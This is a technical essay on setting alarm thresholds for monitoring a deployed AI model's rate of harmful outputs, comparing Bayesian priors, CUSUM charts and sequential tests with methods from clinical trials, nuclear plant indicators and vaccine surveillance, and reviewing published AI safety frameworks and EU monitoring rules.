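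A tolerance interval describes the range of rates the system normally produces, whereas the tolerance limit is the highest rate the operator will accept. A model with a steady rate of 50 harmful outputs per 100,000 would have a valid tolerance interval, but nearly all of it would lie far above a tolerance limit of 10 per 100,000.

### A beta-binomial limit in a clinical trial

In their protocol-deviation example, Kilaru and colleagues use a fixed limit of 27.17 percent of participants, the 95th percentile of past trials, and a lower predictive warning line. Past trials averaged 17.95 percent, close to the peak of the Beta(13.6, 58.5) prior.

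As participants enrol, the trial team updates the prior and calculates the median of the resulting predictive distribution. It compares this median, rather than the raw share, with the limit and the warning line. Monitoring starts at 30 participants. In a simulated trial of 300 people with a true share of 17.95 percent, the median stayed below the limit throughout. When Kilaru and colleagues raised the true share to 30 percent, the median crossed the warning line and then the limit.

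The prior makes the median slow to reach the limit. At 30 participants, about 15 would need to have deviations before the median passed the 27.17 percent limit. If the true share were 30 percent, the median would on average pass the limit only after about 215 of the 300 participants had enrolled. The warning line is useful because the median would cross it within about the first 100.

The example also mixes the two meanings of tolerance. The limit of 27.17 percent is the level that one past trial in 20 exceeded, so it marks what is unusual. The calculation doesn't show that 27 percent is acceptable or that 28 percent would damage a trial. If past trials were badly run, a limit based on them allows the next one to be nearly as bad. An AI operator that used the 95th percentile of its earlier models' rates as a tolerance limit would have the same problem.

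Past trials may also differ from the new one. Kilaru and colleagues warn that the new trial may then exceed its limit repeatedly, and they suggest adjusting the threshold or using a power prior to give the old data less weight.

### Limits without outside history

They also describe a hierarchical model that needs no past trials, because it compares the hospitals in a trial with each other. The model uses the trial's own data to estimate a common beta distribution for the hospitals' event probabilities. The team then proceeds as follows.

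1. Calculate a range that should contain, say, 90 percent of hospitals.
2. Count the hospitals outside it.
3. Investigate if their share is more than a chosen multiple of the expected 10 percent.

With 20 hospitals and a multiple of two, the team investigates if five or more are outside the range. If each hospital independently had a 10 percent chance of being outside, five or more would be outside about 4 percent of the time.

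An AI operator could treat products, languages or large customers as the hospitals. The method would help find a fault that affects only some of these groups, such as a badly written system prompt in one product. But the groups usually all depend on the same model. If an update tripled the rate in every group, the range would move up with the counts, and no more groups than usual would fall outside it. Kilaru and colleagues count it as an advantage that a trial can act as its own control, but this same property is why an AI operator should not rely on the method alone.

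Their settings also need changing for rare harms. They let both parameters of the beta distribution take any value from 0 to 10 with equal probability, which gives only a 0.05 percent chance that the average share is below 0.1 percent. The normal rate in the standard case is well below that, at 0.005 percent. A gamma distribution for the groups' rates, with a scale based on plausible rates of harm, would work better.

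A team that knows what range to expect can use the same model to set a rule based on a posterior probability. One medical example requires a probability above 0.6 that the chance of a serious side effect is between 3 and 8 percent. An AI operator could similarly require a probability above 0.6 that the rate of harmful outputs is at most 10, and investigate when that requirement isn't met. With a Gamma(20, 4) prior, it would investigate at 29 harmful outputs.

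### Who sets the tolerance limit

Both the posterior rule and the cost formula need a tolerance limit, but neither the European Union's monitoring rules nor the published safety frameworks of xAI and OpenAI give a tolerated number of harmful outputs per turn in real use.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closest. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company undertook to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December of that year, kept both numbers.

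These limits apply to test questions, and converting them to a rate in use requires knowing how often people ask such questions. If one message in 10,000 were a restricted question, a model that answered 1 in 20 of them would produce 0.5 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns. At one message in 100, it would produce 50. The limits also don't specify a sample size. A model that answered 4 of 100 questions would pass, but the 95 percent upper bound on the true share of questions it answers would be about 9 percent.

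The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. It also objects that xAI played down the honesty results of Grok Code Fast 1 because the model was meant for coding, although the written limit made no exception for coding models. If a company can add exceptions after seeing the result, the threshold hardly constrains it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer includes the specific limits. The company instead judges whether a risk is acceptable from the evidence as a whole, with a margin of safety. This may be more honest than using a number with no clear basis, but outsiders can no longer check whether a model passed.

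OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise relies on "holistic judgment". OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they could help someone do, such as whether they could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The framework covers severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, so it isn't meant to limit everyday harmful replies. OpenAI is also rewriting its separate Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

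Other developers may have chosen a number. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with published policies. Companies may also have unpublished internal limits. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists setting risk criteria as an open problem, which suggests that no accepted method exists.

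The law also leaves the alarm threshold to the company. The European Commission's *Article 72*, the current text of that part of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use, with effort proportionate to the risk. The article sets no rate or alarm threshold. The original Act, in *Chapter IX*, called for a monitoring plan template by 2 February 2026, but an amendment gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

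An operator therefore has to choose its own limit and give reasons for it. It can start by calculating how many harmful outputs a limit would permit. At 10 million turns a week, a limit of 10 per 100,000 permits 1,000 harmful outputs a week, and whoever approves the limit should see that figure. If traffic grows tenfold, the same limit permits 10,000, so the operator may want a second limit on the total. The operator can also compare the system with what users would otherwise rely on, such as a web search or a human adviser, if anyone has measured how often those cause the same harm. The previous model's rate is a useful check, but on its own it shows only what the operator has tolerated so far.

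People responsible for the launch date have an interest in a high limit, so someone else should make the final decision. The operator should also fix the limit before seeing the new model's results. Even then, a limit can do harm if people treat it as a target, a risk that Kilaru and colleagues mention for clinical trials. A team whose model runs at 5 should not let it drift to 9 just because 9 is within the limit.

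### Harms where one event is enough

For some harms, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, the operator should act after a single confirmed case. A rule that waits for a posterior probability of 50 percent would not trigger that early, but a cut-off based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can. Suppose the prior is Gamma(1, 100), with a mean of 0.01 per 100,000 turns, and the tolerance limit is 0.1. The prior probability that the rate is above the limit is 0.0045 percent, and one event in the next 100,000 turns raises it to 0.046 percent. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.01 percent, so the operator investigates after one event but not after a week with no events.

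The operator also has a reason to act whatever the rate is, because someone may now have the instructions and others may be about to use the same wording to get them. It can block the request and look for similar conversations before anyone has worked out whether the rate has risen. The EU's rules also call for a response to individual incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that, under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. OpenAI also assesses possible safety incidents individually, whether they come from automated monitoring, employees, users or the press.

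A threshold of one is practical only if the harm is normally very rare. If it occurs about once a year in all the traffic the operator checks, the operator will investigate about once a year. If it occurs about once a week, the operator will be investigating in 63 percent of weeks, and its staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

This kind of rule requires the operator to screen every turn, because grading only 100,000 of 10 million weekly turns gives it a 1 percent chance of seeing any particular event. A grader with 99.9 percent specificity would then produce about 10,000 false flags a week, too many for a small team to read. A second, stricter grader that cleared 99 percent of those false flags would leave about 100 for people to review. It would also clear some real cases, so for the gravest harms the operator should set the second grader's cut-off to miss as few real cases as possible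 and pay for more reviewers.

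## How the choice of prior changes false alarms and missed events

An operator that doubts its earlier records might choose a wide prior as a precaution. This can lead to more or fewer investigations, depending on whether the operator uses the predictive or the posterior rule. The table gives both thresholds for the standard case, again with a 5 percent tail for the predictive rule and a 50 percent cut-off for the posterior rule.

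| Prior | Mean rate | Threshold, predictive rule | Threshold, posterior rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(20, 4) | 5 | 10 | 31 |
| Gamma(10, 2) | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| Gamma(1, 0.2) | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Gamma(1, 0.1) | 10 | 32 | 11 |

The first three priors have the same mean and differ only in weight, from 400,000 turns down to 20,000. As the weight falls, the predictive threshold rises and the posterior threshold falls. The last prior has a weight of 10,000 turns and a higher mean, which moves both thresholds further in the same directions.

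Under the predictive rule, a light prior allows for high normal rates, so high counts are not unusual. With Gamma(1, 0.1), even 31 harmful outputs in a week would not trigger an investigation. Gamma(20, 4) nearly rules out high normal rates, so a count of 10 is unusual.

The posterior rule works like a running total. With a 50 percent cut-off, it raises an alarm when the past and new harmful outputs together exceed the number that the tolerance limit permits over the past and new turns. Gamma(20, 4) acts like four earlier weeks with 20 harmful outputs. Over five weeks the limit permits 50, so the new week can contain 30 without an alarm. For a prior with mean m and weight b, an exposure t and a tolerance limit L,

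alarm threshold = tL + b(L − m) + 1.

This is exact when the prior's first parameter and (b + t)L are whole numbers. In the standard case, it simplifies to 11 + b(10 − m). A prior centred below the tolerance limit therefore raises the threshold, and a heavier prior raises it more. That is why a heavy, low prior makes the predictive rule sensitive but leaves the posterior rule almost unable to trigger on a single week's data.

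### Error rates at each threshold

Suppose the operator tracks 20 kinds of harm, each with a normal rate of 5. The table shows the results at some of the thresholds above and at 13, a threshold discussed again below.

| Investigate at a count of | False alarm in a normal week | False alarms a year, 20 harms | Missed event in a week at rate 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 33 | 7% |
| 11 | 1.4% | 14 | 12% |
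| 13 | 0.2% | 2 | 27% |
| 17 | 0.002% | 0.02 | 66% |
| 31 | almost none | almost none | 99.98% |

Every prior leads to a threshold on the same weekly count, so changing the prior only changes which row of the table the operator uses. Earlier records are still valuable because they show the normal rate, which is needed to fill in the second column.

A threshold of 10 gives a false alarm about every eleven days, which might be too many for a small team. Raising the threshold to 13 removes about 31 of the 33 false alarms a year. This makes it more likely that a rise will be missed in any one week, but a rise that lasts can trigger the alarm the following week. At a threshold of 13, the chance of missing a tripled rate two weeks in a row is 7 percent, the same as the chance of missing it for one week at a threshold of 10. If detecting the harm a week later is acceptable, 13 looks like the better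 choice.

### When the prior is centred on the wrong rate

Suppose the previous model produced 48 harmful outputs in 400,000 turns. The operator uses Gamma(48, 4) as the prior for the weekly rate, with a mean of 12, but the new model's normal rate is only 5 a week. Under the posterior rule, the alarm threshold is 3, and the count reaches it in about 88 percent of normal weeks. If the operator monitored 20 such harms, that would produce about 910 false alarms a year. Under the predictive rule, the threshold is 20. False alarms almost disappear, but if the rate triples to 15, the operator misses the rise in about 88 percent of weeks.

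The first mistake is easier to notice because a team with 17 or 18 false alarms in its first week would look for a fault in the threshold, while a team with no alarms might conclude that the model was behaving well.

A prior can also be too low. If the operator uses Gamma(20, 4) and the new model's normal rate is 8, which is still tolerable, the predictive rule triggers an investigation in 28 percent of normal weeks. The posterior rule triggers almost no investigations.

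Adding each week's data to the record corrects a wrong prior, but slowly. If the rate is 15 from the first week and the operator uses the posterior rule with Gamma(20, 4), the alarm has a 47 percent chance of sounding by week four and about a 70 percent chance by week five. If the model first ran for ten weeks at the normal rate, the later data would have to outweigh those weeks as well as the prior, and the alarm would typically sound 15 weeks after the rate rose.

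### Robust mixture priors

A robust mixture prior combines a tight distribution, which represents the earlier records, with a wide one in case those records don't apply. For example, the operator could give 80 percent of the weight to Gamma(20, 4) and 20 percent to Gamma(1, 0.1). After a count of x, the weight on the wide part becomes

w · P_wide(x) / [w · P_wide(x) + (1 − w) · P_tight(x)],

where w is the starting weight, and P_wide(x) and P_tight(x) are the chances that each part gave to that count. In a normal week with five harmful outputs, the weight on the wide part falls from 20 to 8 percent. A count of 13 has a 2.6 percent chance under the wide part and a 0.33 percent chance under the tight part, so the weight on the wide part rises to 67 percent.

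After a count of 13, the probability that the rate is above 10 is 52 percent, compared with 36 percent after a count of 12. The posterior rule therefore raises the alarm at 13 instead of 31. The operator gets the two false alarms a year shown in the table, and misses a tripled rate in 27 percent of weeks instead of nearly all of them.

The starting weight is a matter of judgement, but it affects the threshold only modestly. The threshold would be 12 with a weight of 50 percent, 15 with 5 percent, and 17 with 1 percent. Even a little doubt about the earlier records makes the posterior rule far more sensitive.

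The threshold also depends on the shape of the wide part. If an operator replaces Gamma(1, 0.1) with a much vaguer prior, such as Gamma(1, 0.001), which has a mean of 1,000, the threshold rises to 17. The vaguer prior spreads its probability over such a large range that it gives very little to any particular count, including 13, so the tight part keeps most of its weight after a surprising count. The wide part should cover the rates that a broken model might plausibly have and not much more.

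Under the predictive rule, the mixture prior makes the alarm less sensitive. Its wide part gives high counts more probability, so the threshold rises from 10 to 15, and the operator misses a tripled rate in 47 percent of weeks instead of 7 percent. An operator that uses the predictive rule to start investigations and the posterior rule for drastic responses should use the tight prior for investigations and the mixture for drastic responses.

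Priors from a hierarchical model already have some of this robustness. Röver and Friede point out that averaging over the unknown spread between studies gives the prior heavier tails than a normal distribution, so new data outweigh it when the two conflict. An operator can lose this protection by replacing the hierarchical prior with a gamma distribution to make updating easier. The gamma distribution may match the prior's median and 95th percentile but have much less probability far above the 95th percentile.

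### Checking whether the prior conflicts with the data

To check a prior, the operator calculates the probability, under that prior, of a count at least as extreme as the one observed. For a Gamma(48, 4) prior and a model whose true rate is 5 harmful outputs per week, the check quickly shows a poor fit. Under that prior, the chance of five or fewer harmful outputs in the first week is only 3.2 percent, but 62 percent of weeks at the true rate have counts that low. After four weeks, the total would be about 20, and the chance of a total that low under the prior is about one in 2,000.

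For high counts, this is the same calculation as the predictive rule. Under a Gamma(20, 4) prior, the chance of 13 or more harmful outputs in a week is 0.6 percent. If a week has 13, either the prior was wrong about the normal rate or something has raised it, and the probability alone doesn't show which. To find out, an investigator has to look at the outputs, the grader and recent changes to the model.

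Replacing the prior automatically after a conflict is therefore risky. Under the posterior rule, switching to Gamma(1, 0.1) when the chance is below 1 percent would give an alarm at a count of 13, as the mixture does. Under the predictive rule, the same switch would raise the threshold to 32 just when the count had become suspicious. Fitting a new prior to the high counts would be a similar mistake, because the operator would then treat the raised rate as normal.

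The check also misses many conflicts when data are scarce. If the normal rate is 8 and the prior is Gamma(20, 4), a 5 percent check misses the conflict in 72 percent of weeks. The check hardly ever flags a very wide prior, because almost any count is plausible under such a prior. Passing the check for a week or two is therefore weak evidence that the prior is right.

### The nuclear safety index

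The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced the same problems when it designed an indicator for important safety systems in power stations, such as emergency generators and cooling pumps. The Mitigating Systems Performance Index estimates how far equipment failures and downtime over three years have raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of more than one in a million turns the indicator from green to white, which brings extra attention from the regulator. According to NRC instructions for a pilot at 20 reactors, one aim of the pilot was to define acceptable false positive and false negative rates.

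To estimate failure rates from small counts, the index uses a "constrained noninformative" prior. This prior keeps the industry's average failure rate as its mean but is meant to contain as little other information as possible. *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (probabilistic safety assessment), by Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), tests how the prior responds to data. Its example is a pump that fails to start once in 1,000 attempts on average, with new data from 50 attempts.

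If the pump failed in 25 of the 50 attempts, the estimated failure probability would be only 5 percent under the constrained prior, compared with 50 percent under the Jeffreys prior. Kelly and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the constrained prior's light tail, which puts only a 0.1 percent chance on failure probabilities above about 1 percent. The prior is equivalent to half a failure in 498 attempts, about ten times as many attempts as in the new data.

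They compared it with three alternatives that had a similar centre:

- A logistic-normal prior, which resembles a log-normal curve but cannot exceed 100 percent. Its estimate followed the data closely once there were more than three failures.
- A logistic-Cauchy prior, with much heavier tails. It moderated the estimate after zero or one failure, but from two failures onwards the data determined the result.
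- A mixture of a "good" and a "degraded" state, with a 1 percent starting chance that the pump was degraded. After ten failures it gave an estimate of 5.75 percent, the same as if the pump were known to be degraded, although the observed share was 20 percent.

With the mixture prior, the analysis could detect the pump's deterioration but underestimated its severity, because the prior's degraded state had a mean failure probability of only 1 percent. The prior also has five parameters to set, which Kelly and colleagues consider a significant practical disadvantage. An AI operator using such a prior would need a degraded state that includes rates well above the one it hopes to catch.

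The constrained prior would cause no trouble in the standard case, but it can hide a severe failure if the harm is rare enough. For a mean of 5 per 100,000 turns, the prior is Gamma(0.5, 0.1), which carries only as much weight as 10,000 turns. For a grave harm expected at 0.01 per 100,000 turns, it is Gamma(0.5, 50), which carries as much weight as 50 weeks of grading. Suppose the tolerance limit is 0.1 and three harmful outputs appear in one week. The posterior mean would be only 0.07, and the probability of a rate above the limit would be 18 percent, too low for an alarm at a 50 percent cut-off. The predictive rule would have raised an alarm at the first harmful output, because the prior gave only a 1 percent chance of seeing any that week.

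The pilot also exposed two kinds of faulty indicator, which NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* calls "invalid" and "insensitive". An invalid indicator turned white after one more failure than expected. At the Palo Verde 2 reactor in Arizona, for example, one pump's failure to start pushed the index to three times the threshold. An insensitive indicator would have turned white only after very many similar failures.

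The NRC's staff proposed a separate remedy for each. The "frontstop" limits how much the single most important failure can add to the index, so that one failure does not normally turn the indicator white. It would have kept Palo Verde 2 green. The "backstop" turns the indicator white when the number of failures is far above the industry norm, whatever the index value. At San Onofre 2 in California, cooling-water pumps failed six times in two years, but low downtime offset the failures, so the index stayed near its baseline. The backstop was seven failures, so one more would have turned the indicator white.

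An AI operator could put similar bounds on any threshold it calculates from a prior. In the standard case, it might never investigate fewer than 8 harmful outputs and always investigate 13 or more. The posterior threshold of 31 from Gamma(20, 4) would become 13, and the threshold of 3 from Gamma(48, 4) would become 8. The lower bound would cut false alarms under Gamma(48, 4) from 88 to 13 percent of normal weeks. The lower bound should not apply to harms for which one event is enough to justify an investigation.

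Fixed bounds also have error rates. An NRC paper on monitoring the AP1000, a newer reactor design, states that the existing performance limits were originally designed to prevent false positives, and that tightening them would require a careful analysis of benefits and possible harm.

### Error rates in clinical trials

Drug regulators have argued about a related question for years. In a drug trial, a false alarm is a type I error, which means concluding that an ineffective treatment works. Power is the chance of detecting a treatment that does work. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) explains that companies submitting a Bayesian design often have to show its type I error rate and power, as they would for a conventional design.

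This requirement removes much of the apparent gain from borrowing. In a talk summarised in EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), the statistician Annette Kopp-Schneider showed that borrowing can raise the type I error rate and doesn't inherently increase power if that rate must be strictly controlled. Similarly, in the standard case, if the operator allows at most 1.4 percent false alarms at a rate of 5, the threshold has to be at least 11 under every prior. A threshold of 11 misses 12 percent of weeks at a rate of 15, and higher thresholds miss more.

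Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed*, argue that regulators should stop requiring trials to control the type I error rate. They consider it inconsistent to design a trial by Bayesian principles and then adjust it to satisfy a different theory of probability. They propose using the false discovery probability instead, which is the chance that a positive conclusion is wrong once a trial has reached one. Regulators would set the highest acceptable value, and a trial would count as successful only if the posterior probability of a mistake was below it.

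An investigator who has just received an alarm will find the probability that it is false more useful than the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal weeks that trigger an alarm. Suppose the expected number of harmful outputs is 15 in one week out of 100 and 5 in the rest. At a threshold of 10, the false-alarm rate is only 3.2 percent, but 77 percent of alarms are false because normal weeks are so much more common. At a threshold of 13, only 21 percent are false.

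The share of alarms that are false depends on how often the rate rises. If the rate rose to 15 in one week out of 20, 39 percent of alarms at a threshold of 10 would be false, instead of 77 percent. An operator with a new model has little idea which figure is right, but it can calculate the false-alarm rate from the normal rate alone. Arjas and Gasbarra show that their error limits hold automatically, but only in the sense that the posterior probabilities are right under the chosen prior, so a regulator who doubts that prior has no reason to rely on the limits.

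Participants at the workshop discussed a compromise, the average type I error, which averages the false-alarm rate over the plausible values of the unknown normal rate. With a threshold of 11, the false-alarm rate is 1.4 percent if the normal rate is exactly 5, but 10 percent if it is 7. The average over a Gamma(20, 4) prior is 2.6 percent. A stricter operator who wanted at most 5 percent alarms at every tolerable rate up to 10 would need a threshold of 16, and would miss a tripled rate in 57 percent of weeks.

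AI operators don't have to satisfy a drug regulator, but they need the false-alarm rate to decide how many investigators to employ, and the probability that an alarm is false to decide how drastically to respond. It makes sense to calculate both, and to give that probability as a range. Arjas and Gasbarra also suggest using two priors, one approved by the regulator for declaring that a treatment works and another approved by the sponsor for abandoning the trial. Similarly, an AI company could let its safety team choose the prior for starting investigations and have a different group approve the prior for withdrawing a model.

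### What borrowing does to a quality tolerance limit

Methods for quality tolerance limits have had less scrutiny. The overview behind the earlier protocol-deviation example did not formally evaluate the error rates of its Bayesian methods. Poythress, Lee and colleagues (2024) argued in *Pharmaceutical Statistics* that monitoring should detect a likely breach as early as possible while limiting false alarms.

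In a rough calculation for that example, the updated median exceeds the 27.17 percent limit at the end of the trial only if at least 88 of the 300 participants have deviations. This almost never happens if the true share is the expected 17.95 percent. If the true share is 30 percent, the median ends below the limit in about 38 percent of trials, while the raw share, which ignores the prior, ends below it in about 14 percent. The prior therefore more than doubles the chance of a miss. It prevents few false alarms by the end of the trial, because the raw share would hardly ever exceed the limit in a normal trial by then. The prior could still prevent false alarms near the start, when the raw share is unstable.

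Yuan and colleagues describe a 2018 drug-safety method by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues that uses current and past data in separate steps. It first screens for possible problems with a posterior probability from a Poisson model, then uses historical data in a sensitivity analysis. An AI operator could do the same by raising an alarm under a light prior and then checking earlier records for a harmless explanation. In the standard case, the posterior rule with Gamma(1, 0.2) would raise the alarm at 12 harmful outputs.

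### Testing a prior before use

An operator can find most of these problems before release by calculating how its threshold would behave in hypothetical situations. Lee describes a method that uses two separate distributions. The operator will use the first, the fitting prior, to analyse the counts. The second, the sampling prior, generates the true rates in the test and can include rates that are unlikely under the fitting prior. If the operator used the same distribution for both, it would only learn how well the alarm works when its assumptions are correct.

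1. Fix the fitting prior, the rule, its cut-off and the weekly exposure, then find the lowest count that triggers an alarm.
2. List the situations to test. They should include a normal week, the smallest rise that the alarm must catch, a normal rate that the prior has wrong, and harmful outputs that arrive in clumps.
3. Calculate how often an alarm occurs in each. A spreadsheet can do this for independent counts. For clumped conversations or grader errors, simulate many weeks instead.
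4. Convert the results into false alarms a year across all harms, and into the usual delay before the alarm catches a rise.
5. Repeat with the prior's mean halved and doubled, and with its weight halved and doubled.
6. Run the rule on the weekly records of earlier models, using only the information available at the time.
7. Record the prior, the test results and the planned response to a conflict before seeing the new model's counts.

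The table shows the third step for two thresholds. The threshold of 10 comes from the Gamma(20, 4) prior under the predictive rule, and the threshold of 13 comes from the robust mixture prior under the posterior rule.

| True situation | Weeks with an alarm, threshold 10 | Weeks with an alarm, threshold 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate of 5, independent outputs | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Normal rate of 5, clumped so that the variance is 10 | 9.0% | 2.5% |
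| Normal rate is really 8 | 28% | 6.4% |
| Rise to 15 | 93% | 73% |

For 20 harms, clumping would increase false alarms at a threshold of 13 from about two a year to 25. A normal rate of 8 would instead increase them to 66. The operator should therefore measure clumping in its old records before spending more time on the exact weight of the prior.

Simulations need enough repetitions to measure rare alarms. Lee says companies typically use 10,000 or 100,000 and report a 95 percent interval. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.2 percent, an operator who simulates 10,000 weeks would see about 20 false alarms and could easily estimate the rate as 0.12 or 0.3 percent. With 100,000 weeks, the uncertainty would be about a third as large.

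The fifth step matters because no operator knows its prior exactly. Picard and Vander Wiel argue in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions* that, for informative priors, it is often false to assume that one precisely defined distribution can accurately summarise prior knowledge. For the posterior rule with Gamma(20, 4), doubling the mean to 10 lowers the threshold from 31 to 11, and doubling the weight raises it to 51. When such changes move the threshold this far, the operator should use a mixture, put bounds on the threshold, or choose the other rule. If the threshold moves by only one or two, the prior is good enough to start with.

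## Checking the threshold week after week

The error rates so far describe a single week, but an operator applies its threshold every week. With a threshold of 11 in the standard case, a normal week has a 1.4 percent chance of a false alarm. Over a year of normal weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^52 ≈ 52 percent.

Two averages describe repeated checks better than the weekly chance of an alarm does. The average run length is the mean number of checks until an alarm when the rate stays constant. It should be long at the normal rate, and with a threshold of 11 it is 73 weeks. The detection delay is the mean number of weekly counts from a rise in the rate until the alarm, and it should be short. With the same threshold, it is 1.1 weeks if the rate rises to 15 a week and 2.4 weeks if it rises to 10.

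Raising the threshold to 13 reduces false alarms, but the operator then ignores a lot of evidence. Suppose three successive weeks bring 10, 11 and 12 harmful outputs. None of these counts reaches 13, yet at the normal rate the chance of a three-week total of 33 or more is only about one in 25,000. Better methods add up the evidence from week to week.

### Cumulative sum charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed a reference value, and the total never falls below zero:

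new sum = max(0, old sum + this week's count − reference value).

The best reference value for detecting a rise from 5 to 15 is (15 − 5)/ln(15/5), or about 9.1. Only counts above this value are more probable at a rate of 15 than at 5. Rounding it to 9 keeps the sums whole. Weekly counts of 5, 11 and 12 then give sums of 0, 2 and 5. If the operator investigates when the sum reaches 4, the third week triggers an alarm.

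The table compares this chart with two single-week thresholds and with a second chart, whose reference value of 7 suits a rise from 5 to 10. The delays are calculated assuming that the sum is zero when the rate rises.

| Rule | Weeks between false alarms at rate 5 | Delay at rate 8 | Delay at rate 10 | Delay at rate 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more in one week | 73 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 13 or more in one week | 495 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
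| CUSUM, reference 9, alarm at 4 | 434 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| CUSUM, reference 7, alarm at 8 | about 670 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The charts help detect smaller rises, but they hardly help with a tripled rate, because one week of data is nearly enough to detect it. The chart with a reference of 7 gives fewer false alarms than a threshold of 13 and detects a doubled rate a week and a half sooner. It also detects a rate of 8 in half the time, though an operator that considers 8 harmless may not want that alarm.

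### Sequential tests in vaccine surveillance

Health authorities face a similar problem after they approve a vaccine. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a group of health plans monitor the records of over nine million people. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes how the project began weekly checks with the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In the standard case, the test would compare how probable the whole record is at a rate of 15 and at a rate of 5. After t weeks and C harmful outputs in total, the likelihood ratio is

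3^C × e^(−10t).

The operator raises an alarm if the ratio passes an upper bound, declares the rate normal if the ratio falls below a lower bound, and otherwise waits another week.

The team found that the result could depend on the size of the rise it tested for. One new childhood vaccine appeared to raise a risk under one test but not under another. Davis's explanation is sound, though it contradicts his account of which test gave which answer. Suppose the true rate in the standard case is a steady 8. Evidence of a rise will build up in a test of 10 against 5, while evidence that the rate is normal will build up in a test of 15 against 5.

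The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximised test, MaxSPRT, which compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If the operator expected μ harmful outputs by now and has found c, which is more than μ, the logarithm of the ratio is

(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ).

The operator raises an alarm when this statistic passes a critical value, which depends on how long the surveillance will last. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives a critical value of 4.11 for a period with 250 expected events, or 50 weeks in the standard case. This value keeps the chance of any false alarm in that period to at most 5 percent. The operator would investigate at 13 harmful outputs in the first week, a total of 35 after four weeks, or a total of 297 after 50 weeks.

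That last figure is only 5.9 a week, so the test will eventually find a rise well within the tolerance limit. An operator that cares only about intolerable rates should calculate μ from a rate of 10 instead of 5.

Kulldorff and Silva also found that it helps to wait for a minimum number of events before signaling, because a test that can signal after a single early event needs a higher critical value later. For a doubled risk and a period with 20 expected events, requiring at least three events raised the chance of detection from 92.1 to 93.6 percent and slightly shortened the average time to a signal. They consider a minimum of three to six reasonable. Harms that warrant action after a single event need a separate rule.

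MaxSPRT has a good record with real data. In 2005 it helped monitor a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Davis reports that children who received the combined vaccine had 1.98 times the risk of seizures of children who received two separate injections (interval 1.43 to 2.73). After further analyses confirmed the result, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on the records of about eight million insured people, in which MaxSPRT found four of five known drug risks and raised no alarm for two drugs chosen as harmless controls.

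In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 recent vaccine studies that used such rapid checks. Of these, 61 percent used some form of the probability ratio test, 56 percent checked the data weekly, and 78 percent compared the data with historical rates.

MaxSPRT suits vaccines better than AI models in one respect. A vaccine that causes seizures does so from the first dose, whereas a model's rate of harmful outputs can rise after months of normal behaviour. If the rate tripled after 20 normal weeks, those weeks would dilute the increase in the cumulative total, and MaxSPRT would typically need four weeks to signal, compared with one or two for the CUSUM.

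The operator also has to decide in advance how long to monitor. Bu, Schuemie and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction*, simulated a team that planned 12 monthly checks and then continued to 24. The team's false-alarm rate was 6.6 percent instead of the intended 5.

### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test needs no planned end. It uses the same likelihood ratio as Wald's test but only the upper bound. While the rate is normal, the expected value of the ratio is always 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the ratio ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 5 percent, the operator investigates when the ratio reaches 20.

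In the standard case, 12 harmful outputs in the first week are enough to raise an alarm, because the ratio is then 3^12 × e^(−10), or about 24, which is above the threshold of 20. Eleven give a ratio of only 8. After t weeks the total must be at least 9.1t + 2.7, which means 21 after two weeks and 40 after four. The true chance of a false alarm is below 1 percent, partly because a count that raises the ratio above 20 often raises it well above 20.

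The operator can also check more often than once a week without breaking the guarantee. Silva and Kulldorff recommend collecting safety data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive. If the rate were 15 from the start, daily checks would typically raise the alarm after three or four days.

This test is even slower than MaxSPRT when the rate rises late. Each normal week divides the ratio by about 90, so after ten normal weeks the ratio would take about eight weeks at a tripled rate to reach 20. The operator can shorten this delay by starting a new test each month and dividing the 5 percent among the year's twelve tests. Each test then needs a ratio of 240 to raise an alarm, which would take 15 harmful outputs in the first week.

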